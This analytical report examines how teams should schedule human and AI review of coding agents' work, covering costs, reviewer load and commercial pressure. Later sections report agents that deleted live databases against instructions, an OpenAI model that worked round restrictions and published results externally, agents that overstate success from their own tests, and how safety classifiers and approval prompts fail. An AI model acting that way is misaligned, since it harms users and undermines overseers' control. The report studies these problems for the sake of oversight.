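These figures imply only about 8% more pull requests per reviewer, but that can add a lot of delay when reviewers are already busy. In the simple model, a reviewer at 80% utilisation who gets 8% more work ends up at 86%, and the average time from arrival to finished review grows by about 46%. This is close to the 49% increase partly by luck, since reviewers also sent more work back and much of the ten days isn't spent waiting for a reviewer. Still, managers should expect delays to grow by a larger percentage than review load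 when reviewers are busy.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active a year earlier, to keep undetected AI users out of the comparison group. Among developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work unattended, commits rose 180%, pull requests rose about 150%, and software releases rose only 30%.

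They explain the shrinkage with a production model in which each stage combines what the stage before it delivers with human effort. How well one can stand in for the other is measured by the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If both inputs start with equal weight, which is a simplification for illustration, a stage's output is

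((x⁻³ + h⁻³)/2)^(−1/3),

where x is the work arriving and h the human effort, each set to 1 at the start. Doubling x while h stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of x raises it by 26%. On this model, giving a team more agents without more reviewers soon achieves almost nothing.

Review is only one of the human steps that could cause this loss. MIT Sloan's account of the work quotes the researchers on the testing, polishing and search for a market that remain after the code is written. The GitHub data can't show how much of the loss happened at the checkpoint.

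### Did output or quality suffer?

| | He and colleagues | Chen and Stratton | Demirer and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | One company, 802 developers | Over 700 companies | Over 100,000 GitHub developers |
| Pull requests | 2.09 times per developer | Up 23% per company | About 2.5 times per developer |
| Output further on | No data | No significant change in completed tasks and features | Releases up 30% |
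| Sign of quality | Reverts flat | Share sent back nearly doubled | Only indirect, from app use |

The studies measure output at different stages of development. A company can merge twice as many pull requests without finishing more features, and He and colleagues could not check for this because they had no access to the firm's task tracker. But they classified pull requests by title, and the number that added features grew 2.1 times per developer at the usage levels of April 2026. Their company was a favourable case, with no limits on AI spending and many new repositories. In its older code, the gain was about 12% and not statistically significant.

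The two studies disagree about quality, though less than they first seem to. He and colleagues studied code after the merge. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Chen and Stratton studied code before the merge and found reviewers sending back nearly twice the share of work. Both findings can be true if the reviewers were catching the additional mistakes. He and colleagues also found no more rounds of revision on AI-authored changes, but they compared changes by the same developer in the same month, so a rise that affected all code at once wouldn't show up.

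Chen and Stratton's findings seem to have changed over time. Jellyfish described an earlier version of their paper, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, as showing no apparent harm to code quality. The later version covers more companies and separates agents from the older assistants that complete a line as the programmer types, which may account for the change. Jellyfish isn't a neutral reporter, because it sells tools to the companies in the sample. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) notes Chen and Stratton's warning that adoption is recent. About 95% of the companies had adopted agents by the end, but many are still working out how to use them.

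Demirer and colleagues come closest to asking whether anyone benefited. The number of new apps rose on the largest marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or people hadn't found them, and they acknowledge that they can only infer quality from ratings and downloads.

None of the three can show whether less review let serious errors through. A revert reflects a mistake that someone noticed quickly, so a security hole that nobody has found yet does not add to the number of reverts.

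### Work that nobody reviews

Much agent-written code is merged without human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, and they closed faster than other changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged pull requests from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. The human review rate for changes without traceable AI use stayed at about 80%. The rate for AI-written changes was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap vanished when each contributor counted equally, so a few very productive people account for it. People who run fleets of agents had the lowest review rate, at under 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so their earlier habits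 explain part of the difference between them and other contributors.

A pull request with no recorded review may still have been reviewed. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) notes that some developers now check changes inside their conversation with the agent, which leaves no trace in the pull request. The same paper cites GitHub's count of more than 17 million agent-opened pull requests a month in June 2026. It also cites Faros AI, a vendor of developer analytics, which found that median time in review rose by 441.5% between its customers' periods of lowest and highest AI adoption, and that the number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%. An overloaded review queue would produce both increases, but the figures cover only the vendor's own customers, and periods of high adoption differ from earlier ones in other ways.

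### Setting the number of agents

These findings suggest working back from the reviewer's available hours to the number of agents. Suppose one engineer can spend half of each working day, or 20 hours a week, on review, and the team plans to fill 80% of that time. Those 16 hours are enough for 38 reviews of five-hour episodes, or about 190 agent-hours a week. That is roughly one agent running day and night, or nearly five running during office hours. With one-hour episodes, the same 16 hours of review cover only 56 agent-hours.

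The team also needs a rule for when the review queue grows anyway. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the pressure led to more approvals without comment and more changes that skipped human review, neither of which showed up in the count of merged pull requests. If nobody starts a new episode once the number awaiting review reaches a limit, the shortage of reviewers shows up as idle agents, which are cheap at $10 an hour.

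A team that plants known errors, as "Calculating the interval between reviews" suggests, can also estimate its own fatigue curve by recording how many reviews the reviewer had already done that day when each planted error came up. This takes several hundred planted errors, so most teams would have to pool results over months or with other teams. Until then, it is still worth recording each review's position in the day, because this takes little effort and makes a run of very short reviews late in the afternoon easy to spot.

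## Reducing review work without lengthening episodes

A team with too few reviewers can keep its episodes short if it makes each review quicker or has people do fewer reviews. In the hypothetical 40-hour job with a one-hour cap, the reviewer spends 10.5 hours on the fixed part of reviews and 1.4 hours on reading, for a total of 11.9. Halving the reading time would save about 40 minutes, while halving the fixed time would save more than five hours. If she read every line, at 24 minutes per agent-hour, reading would take nearly 17 hours, and halving that would save more than halving the fixed time.

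### Better handoffs

Reviewers spend part of the fixed time reopening the task and getting the program to run, and a good handoff does some of this in advance. A standard summary gives the purpose of the work, the changes since the last approval and the decision the reviewer must make. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, recommends including the agent's action and reasoning, an impact assessment and the execution history.

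A script can also start the program and run the tests before the review begins. This matters more for agents' work than for people's. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers and found that, among eight review activities ranked by time spent, running the code was about one place higher when AI had written the change. If getting the program running takes six of the 15 fixed minutes, scripting it cuts the cost of the job with hourly reviews from $1,612 to about $1,191, and the reviewer's time from 11.9 hours to 7.7.

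The evidence that better summaries save time is indirect. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, classified the descriptions of 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects. Stating what kind of feedback the author wanted was the best predictor of acceptance and of active discussion. They also cite earlier studies, some linking description templates to shorter reviews and others linking longer descriptions to longer reviews. Complicated changes need more explanation, so the latter link doesn't prove that long descriptions waste time. These findings are all correlations, and the pull requests date from 2019 or earlier, so people wrote them rather than agents.

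Two randomised trials at Meta in late 2024 offer some evidence on what reviewers should see. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews took longer when reviewers saw patches that an AI system had suggested in response to their comments. The slowdown disappeared when the tool showed the patches to the code's author and collapsed them for the reviewer. An agent's reasoning and execution history probably belong behind a link too, for reviewers to open if they need them.

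Splitting the work into small changes with one purpose each reduces reading time. An agent that writes 200 lines an hour produces 1,000 lines in a five-hour episode, well above the 200 to 400 lines per review that Smart Bear recommended based on the Cisco analysis. The agent can hand over the same work as four changes, and the reviewer can read them in one sitting so that she spends the fixed part of the review time only once. She may then miss faults in how the changes fit together. A team would notice these faults when each change passes its own tests but the whole program fails.

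### The agent's own summary

It is dangerous for a reviewer to trust a tidy summary without checking it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests. As in a chain of episodes, each request started a fresh conversation on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents didn't see the results. On average, the agents finished 51% of the chains with everything working.

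The agents typically declared a request done once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. An accurate summary that all tests pass can therefore give the reviewer almost no information about whether the code is correct. Requests built on an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as those built on correct code.

Checks from outside the agent worked better. Telling the agent only that verification had failed, and letting it try one repair, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. For the two models examined, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of saying only that verification had failed. With repairs, the share of chains in which an earlier test broke also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. A team should therefore rerun all the earlier tests after each repair, using tests that the agent can't edit.

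Even independent tests don't replace review. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that stronger tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 agent-written patches that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. If reviewers start treating a passed test run as approval, their reviews will get shorter, but more bugs will turn up after approval.

### Reviewing a sample

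Reviewing only some episodes saves both fixed and reading time. Factories face the same choice with incoming parts, and the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for it in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). Let p be the average share of defective items, k₁ the cost of inspecting one item, and k₂ the cost of letting a defective one through. Inspecting nothing is cheapest if p is below k₁/k₂, and inspecting everything is cheapest if p is above it. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* illustrates this all-or-none rule with a pack of cards in which clubs are defective parts.

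Inspecting one more item costs k₁ and saves p·k₂ on average. When the defect rate is stable, this comparison is the same for every item, so if one item is worth inspecting, all of them are.

In the invented job with one-hour episodes, p is 4.9% and a review costs $28.33, so reviewing every episode and reviewing none cost the same when a missed error costs about $581. The cost of reviewing a random sample always falls between the two. If a missed error costs $1,000, reviewing all 40 episodes costs $1,133, not counting repeated work. Reviewing a random quarter costs $1,746, and reviewing none costs $1,951 in missed errors. If a missed error costs only $400, reviewing none is cheapest, at $780, and reviewing a random quarter costs $869.

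Sampling is still a good way to measure an agent. If reviewers check 60 randomly chosen episodes and find three with errors, the error rate is about 5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 14%. But when the process is stable, the number of errors in the sample is independent of the number in the unchecked episodes. With a quarter of the episodes reviewed, the 40-hour job still has an average of 1.5 errors in the other 30, and 78% of finished chains contain at least one error, compared with 86% if nobody reviews anything. Deming objected to sampling for a similar reason, saying that it guarantees that "some customers will get defective products" (quoted in Baudin, 2017).

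The rule needs two corrections for chains. First, k₂ is higher for early episodes, because an error in episode 3 can spoil everything up to episode 40, whereas a defective bolt doesn't damage the next bolt. Second, the defect rate may be unstable, because a new model version or kind of task can move it from one side of k₁/k₂ to the other. A small random sample can then show which policy is right. Baudin writes that the usual practice with suppliers is to accept shipments from trusted ones without inspection and to inspect everything from new ones until quality improves. A team that samples can tell its policy is failing when the final review or a customer finds errors that began in episodes nobody checked.

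### Reviewing by risk

When errors cost much more in some episodes than in others, Deming's comparison can show that it is cheapest to review only the episodes with the costlier errors. Suppose a missed error costs $2,000 in eight of the 40 one-hour episodes, such as those that change a database or send messages to customers, and $200 in the other 32. Reviewing everything costs $1,133, and reviewing nothing costs about $1,093 in expected errors. Reviewing only the eight costs $227, and expected errors in the other 32 add $312, for a total of $539.

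The saving depends on classifying the episodes correctly. If the team mislabels two of the eight as routine, the expected cost rises by about $138. An episode's consequences are also harder to judge than its reversibility. The design note in the invoicing example was easy to edit, but its mistake would have spread through the whole program. Episodes that produce a plan for later ones therefore belong in the reviewed group, even when their actions are easy to undo.

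AWS recommends sorting an agent's actions into three tiers by risk. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, notifies an operator when it takes medium-risk ones, and waits for a person's approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. A program enforces the tiers before the agent can act, and an automatic filter removes actions that break a policy before they reach the reviewer. GitLab, which sells software for developers, advises teams to widen an agent's autonomy in stages, moving to the next stage only after the agent has reached a stated success rate over enough cases. These are examples of current practice, and neither company offers measurements of how well they work.

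A team needs 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 5% of the time, and 299 to be equally confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Few teams have that many comparable episodes before the next model arrives.

GitLab also warns that reviewers who approve everything create false confidence in a checkpoint. Two signs that a risk-based scheme is failing are that serious errors come from steps labelled routine and that reviewers never reject anything in the top tier. Reviewers might also reject nothing because the agent is doing well, and planting errors would show whether they are catching mistakes.

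### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer costs cents and takes about a minute, so using one at every handoff adds little expense or delay. How much human review it can replace depends on the errors it misses and the correct work it rejects.

Shen and colleagues had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches to Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to the researchers' corrected labels. Depending on the model and effort setting, the reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones. The best setting, Opus 5.5 at high effort, cost 12 cents per review. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, accepting only the patches this reviewer approves raises the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%.

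The labels may be too strict. For 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original request may not have asked for the behaviour that the failing test checks, so some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product runs an AI review before every code submission, though the results are not favourable to that kind of product.

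AI reviewers did much worse in the study by Cuadron and Gupta. Ten models each judged matched pairs of correct and wrong implementations. They were right 53% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Both studies tested Opus 5.5, but on different code and different kinds of error, so it isn't clear why the results differ so much.

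In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested whether review tools could find one known defect in each of 174 pull requests. The best tools found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in other ways. A team that judges a tool by whether its comments seem helpful could therefore badly overestimate how well it catches defects. Pereira and colleagues advise using such tools to assist human reviewers, not to decide what gets merged.

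Reviewers that rewrite code can also break it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 programming-contest problems without running the code. Reviews by Claude Opus 4.7 raised GPT-5.5's share of correct solutions from 71.6% to 89.7%. Reviews by GPT-5.5 lowered Claude's share from 91.4% to 82.8%, fixing three wrong solutions but breaking 13 correct ones.

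### Whether AI reviewers save people time

Studies of AI reviewers in real use show little sign that the tools save time. At one company, developers marked 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments as resolved, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, according to *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024). The trend differed between projects, so the tool may not have caused the whole increase.

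False alarms take up some review time. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, that developers had replied to. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%. They dismissed 35.8% of the comments about functional defects as invalid. Only about one comment in eleven got a reply, so these rates may not hold for the rest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, a much lower rate than for suggestions from people. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code as failing its requirements, and that changing the prompt can reduce these false alarms but increase missed faults.

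A false alarm is much less of a burden if the agent deals with it instead of a person. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected one correct submission in ten, the share of chains completed fell by at most 2 percentage points. An AI reviewer's objections should therefore go to the agent first, and a person should see the work after the agent has repaired it.

Suppose an AI reviewer with the error rates of Opus 5.5 at high effort checks every one-hour episode of the invented job, the agent redoes whatever it rejects, and a person reviews the work every five hours. The job costs about $875, compared with $942 without the AI reviewer, and the person's time falls from 4.3 hours to 3.8. If the AI reviewer replaces the person, the job costs about $442, but 62% of finished chains contain an error. The reviewer's error rates come from single patches and may differ for an hour of work.

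*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that it already makes sense to replace human reviewers with AI. As AI reviewers find more defects, fewer remain for people to find, while human review costs the same, so at some point it is no longer worth the cost. This is Deming's comparison again, and the reasoning is sound. But AI reviewers still miss nearly half or more of the wrong patches, so people still have plenty to find, and the comparison would favour dropping human review only where a missed error costs little.

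### Errors the author and reviewer share

An AI reviewer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Suppose an agent hands over work with 40 errors that it failed to catch. A reviewer that finds 60% of errors, independently of the agent, would catch 24 of them and leave 16. But if 30 of the 40 come from misreading the specification, and the reviewer is a copy of the same model that misreads it in the same way, it can find only the other ten. It would catch six of those and leave 34. Its measured detection rate would be 60% for errors in general but only 15% for the errors this agent leaves behind.

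*Verification Mirage* (2026) had models check wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each answer. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how hard each error was to spot.

Using a different model as the reviewer helps, but different models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. The most capable reviewer may therefore be one of the least independent.

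In Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The paper has a single author, and because the errors were planted, the results don't show which mistakes the writing model would overlook in its own work.

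Each additional AI reviewer helps less than the last. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and estimates that the ten provide as much information as about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for n judges with equal pairwise correlation ρ, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the same figure. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. A person or a test suite written from the specification is more likely than another AI judge to catch errors that all the models miss.

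### Keeping the planning horizon short

Lighter review in deployment doesn't lengthen an agent's planning horizon unless the results feed back into training, as "How a shorter episode limits an agent's planning horizon" explains. Scoring only a sample of episodes during training can lengthen it. If the developer scores every fourth one-hour episode and applies the score to all four, the planning horizon becomes four hours. The horizon stays at one hour if the developer scores the sampled episode alone and rewards only the actions in it.

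An AI reviewer can supply the score if it judges the work as it stands, without finishing the task. Notes from episodes the human reviewer skips can still pass on a bad plan, so at each checkpoint she should read all the notes written since the previous checkpoint, even if she doesn't check the work itself.

The figures in the table come from the invented job with one-hour episodes.

| Option | Cost saved | Errors still missed | Does the limit on the planning horizon survive? |
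| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard summaries and tests run in advance | Fixed time, about $420 if a script saves six minutes per review | Errors that both the tests and the reviewer overlook | Yes, if scores ignore later episodes |
| Smaller changes | Reading time | Faults in how the changes fit together | Yes |
| Reviewing one episode in four | Three quarters of fixed and reading time | Errors in unsampled episodes, leaving 78% of chains with an error | Yes, if each score covers only its own episode |
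| Reviewing by risk | Fixed and reading time for routine episodes | Errors in routine or misclassified episodes | Yes, on the same condition, but someone must read the skipped notes |
| AI reviewer, with a person every five hours | About $67 compared with the person alone | Errors that both overlook | Yes, if the AI reviewer judges only the handoff |
| AI reviewer instead of a person | All human review time | Nearly half of wrong patches or more, leaving 62% of chains with an error | Yes for the reward, but no person reads the notes |

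## Commercial pressure towards longer episodes and lighter reviews

A team that has chosen an episode length and found enough reviewers for it will soon have reasons to lengthen the episodes and shorten the reviews. These reasons come from the team's own finances, from companies that sell agents, and from reviewers who are tired of approving. The pressure is harder to document than run lengths, because companies often publish how long their agents run but seldom explain why.

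### Drift along a flat cost curve

As agents make fewer errors, the cheapest review interval grows, as "Calculating the interval between reviews" shows. A manager who recalculates it every few months will therefore lengthen the episodes without deciding to accept more risk. Most managers probably don't recalculate it and just lengthen the episodes after a few long ones have gone well, but this is a guess.

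If a team lets episodes run too long, its bill rises only slightly. Suppose the agent in the invented job starts making half as many errors. The cheapest interval rises from 5.3 hours to about 7.8, and the job costs about $804. At 12 hours it costs about $832, less than 4% more. Because the cost changes so little around the cheapest interval, a manager can estimate the error rate poorly without spending much more, but she can also miss the drift towards longer episodes. Meanwhile, a three-hour cap, which used to add 7% to the bill, now adds 16%, so it looks increasingly like a waste of money.

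Higher agent prices can instead favor shorter intervals between reviews. If an hour of agent time cost $50 instead of $10, rejected work would cost more, and the cheapest interval would fall to about 2.8 hours. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was already using more than $600 of agent computation a day at list prices, compared with $800 for an engineer's eight-hour day at the hypothetical rate of $100 an hour.

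Faster agents fit more work into an episode of the same duration. In simulated timings on computer-use tasks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives roughly 40 minutes per task for the new model and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A team that switched models and kept one-hour episodes would have nearly twice as much work to check at each review.

### Costs that reach nobody's budget

A team that stops reviewing its agents' work saves money immediately but may not see a rare, expensive error for a year. Suppose one in 2,000 one-hour episodes contains a mistake that costs $100,000 and that a review would have caught. The expected loss is $50 per episode, and a review costs about $28, so the reviews are worth paying for. A team that runs 40 episodes a week would expect about one such mistake a year. If it stops reviewing, it has a 77% chance of going three months without one, and it saves about $14,700 in that time.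 A manager who judges the change by one quarter's results will usually conclude that it worked.

People outside the firm may also bear part of the cost of an error. In the invented job with one-hour episodes, suppose a missed error costs $1,000, of which the firm pays $400 and its customers pay $600. The firm pays $1,133 if it reviews everything and $780 for its share of the errors if it reviews nothing, so it stops reviewing and saves $353, while its customers lose about $1,171. The risk that an agent learns to plan too far ahead is even less likely to affect the firm's decision, since nobody has measured it and the harm could fall on people who never used the agent.

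When agents make destructive mistakes, their users and those users' customers can bear the harm. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, an article in the Japanese trade press, describes an agent that wiped a live database of more than 1,200 records, although its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told it eleven times to change nothing. In another case, an engineer at Amazon Web Services asked an agent to fix a small bug in a tool that shows customers their costs. The agent deleted the live system to rebuild it, and the tool was down for 13 hours in one of the company's Chinese regions. These are second-hand accounts of cases that became known because they went badly, so they can't show how often agents cause this kind of damage.

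Agents rarely take actions that can't be undone. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million randomly chosen tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) by customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, but a manager watching a few agents would seldom see one go wrong.

### Selling unattended hours

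Developers advertise how long their agents can work alone. In September 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had run for 30 hours with minimal oversight while building a whole application (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5*). OpenAI said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying they could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, offers Fable 5 for "days-long" tasks, and Amazon, which resells the model, also says it can work for days at a time. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.

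None of these claims includes the number of attempts, the share that succeeded or the time people spent correcting the result. Long run times are also a strange thing to compete on, since an agent that does the same job in half the time is better.

Companies advertise long runs, and it is reasonable to infer that competition drives them to do so. The Decoder linked Anthropic's quick succession of releases to its rivalry with OpenAI. It is less clear whether customers choose a model by its run time. Developers do build models for long runs, as OpenAI says it did with a model described below. But they don't say in their launch claims how long a stretch of work the training rewards covered, and the planning horizon depends on that.

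### Approvals that people stop reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user by default before every file change and every command. Each approval took seconds, much less than a review between episodes, but stopping every few minutes for permission kept unattended runs short. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), published in March, explains that the company added a new mode because users couldn't start a large task and walk away, and some had turned the checks off completely.

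In auto mode, a separate classifier checks each action before it runs and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic made the mode available to everyone in July and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

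Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses data on permission prompts to justify the change. Users approved 97% of prompts, which alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. But 62% of users had at some point either switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

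Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

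This is the closest thing so far to a measurement of the fatigue curve that Turan had to assume, and it suggests the assumption was too optimistic. Turan assumed that a fresh reviewer catches everything, but Anthropic's fresh testers missed five in six dangerous commands. A person checking after the classifier would have added very little. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of those, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of all the dangerous commands.

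However, the testers had little reason to care, because they were working on code that wasn't theirs in an environment built for the study. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete her own files. The decline within a session may also be partly a selection effect. Unless the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, the testers who had already passed 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

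Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode's share could be lower simply because the system flags auto mode sessions more readily. Users also chose their own mode, and a model did the grading. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

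Auto mode removes the person from the episode and leaves her more to review at the end. Anthropic says that users of the mode on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests, but it didn't assign the mode at random, so keen users may account for much of the difference. Customers such as Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, let agents work overnight and have engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning. A reviewer who is busy 80% of the time and gets 25% more to review will be busy all the time. In the simple queue model of "Staffing the checkpoints", the queue then grows without limit unless the team finds more reviewers or the reviews get lighter.

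In Anthropic's account, commercial interest and safety favor the same approach, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. Still, the finding that people barely read routine prompts fits long-established research on automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), who are critics of the way companies build agents, review that research in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and reach a similar diagnosis. They would redesign oversight so that people can do it well, for instance by adding pauses at important points and rotating reviewers before they tire.

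### How long agents run in practice

Most runs are far shorter than the advertised ones. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic timed each turn in interactive Claude Code sessions, from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These data predate auto mode and the models sold for days-long work, and they exclude runs that no person was steering.

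Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users who have switched off approval prompts can only correct the agent by interrupting it, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if they watched no more closely. Not all interruptions are oversight, either. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

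Agents also end their own runs by asking questions. Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Newer products avoid some of these stops. In OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can ask a question and keep doing work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it makes a sensible assumption where it can, though OpenAI says Astra waits when the decision is consequential.

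### Pressure or better agents

Episodes could be getting longer because agents have improved, because users have learned to use them, or because someone wants more output per reviewer. Anthropic's best evidence on this is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that a purely technical cause would have produced jumps. But users may take up a new model gradually, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, so new models could have lengthened turns without producing visible jumps.

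Improved model capability clearly contributed to longer episodes and lighter reviews. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while average human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic thinks users allow its models less independence than the models could handle. If so, commercial pressure had not yet pushed the typical run past what agents could do, at least by early 2026. Users' expertise seems to matter too. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

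Better data could separate these causes. If run lengths grow among the same people, using the same model on the same kind of task, the model can't be the reason. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its team plans, while large enterprise customers still had to choose it. Comparing run lengths and later bug fixes in both groups before and after that date would show what happens when only the permission changes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* joins records of Claude Code turns to measures of output from GitHub, so outsiders could attempt a similar comparison.

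A team can look for signs of commercial pressure in its own log. Each month it can use its measured error rate and review times to recalculate the interval that best balances review effort against errors, then compare that with the interval it actually uses. If the interval has grown because agents improved, it should shorten again when the team takes on harder work or a new model does worse. If it only ever grows, or if reviews get quicker while reviewers find fewer planted errors, pressure is the more likely explanation. These checks require error counts, which the published figures on run length don't include.

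Approval prompts are the best-documented case so far, because Anthropic has stated its reasons for reducing them. It wanted people to be able to leave the agent running, and it had evidence that they weren't reading the prompts. The evidence that firms lengthen whole episodes for commercial reasons is still indirect.

### OpenAI's pause

Long runs can also cause problems for the developer, which may then cut them back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. A limited group inside the company had used it under monitoring. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way round it. In one case it published results outside the company although its instructions allowed only an internal channel. OpenAI's existing tests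 had not predicted this behaviour, and the company paused access.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that checks both individual actions and the whole sequence, since steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only those OpenAI judged to be low-severity. When OpenAI published its account, the model had been back in use for several weeks without serious trouble.

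OpenAI therefore responded to a problem with long runs by monitoring them more closely. The account mentions no limit on run length, and the company was already adjusting the monitor to interrupt less often. Monitoring also doesn't change the planning horizon from training. The model wasn't on sale, so the pause shows what a developer will do when it bears the risk and loses little revenue.

Restricting one model can also shift work to others. In August OpenAI required its Astra models to run in more secure research environments, and the computing power it allocated to them fell by 59.2% the following week. Increased allocation to its other models offset about 85% of the decline, as OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration*. If a company capped episode length for one agent, some of the work would probably move to agents without a cap.

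The same report contains a practical argument for keeping people involved. Over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Those hours are the time a person would need, so an agent might finish such a task in one or two. The figure doesn't show whether every intervention was necessary, but if many were, a team that stopped checking during these tasks would succeed less often.

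### Customers, courts and the EU

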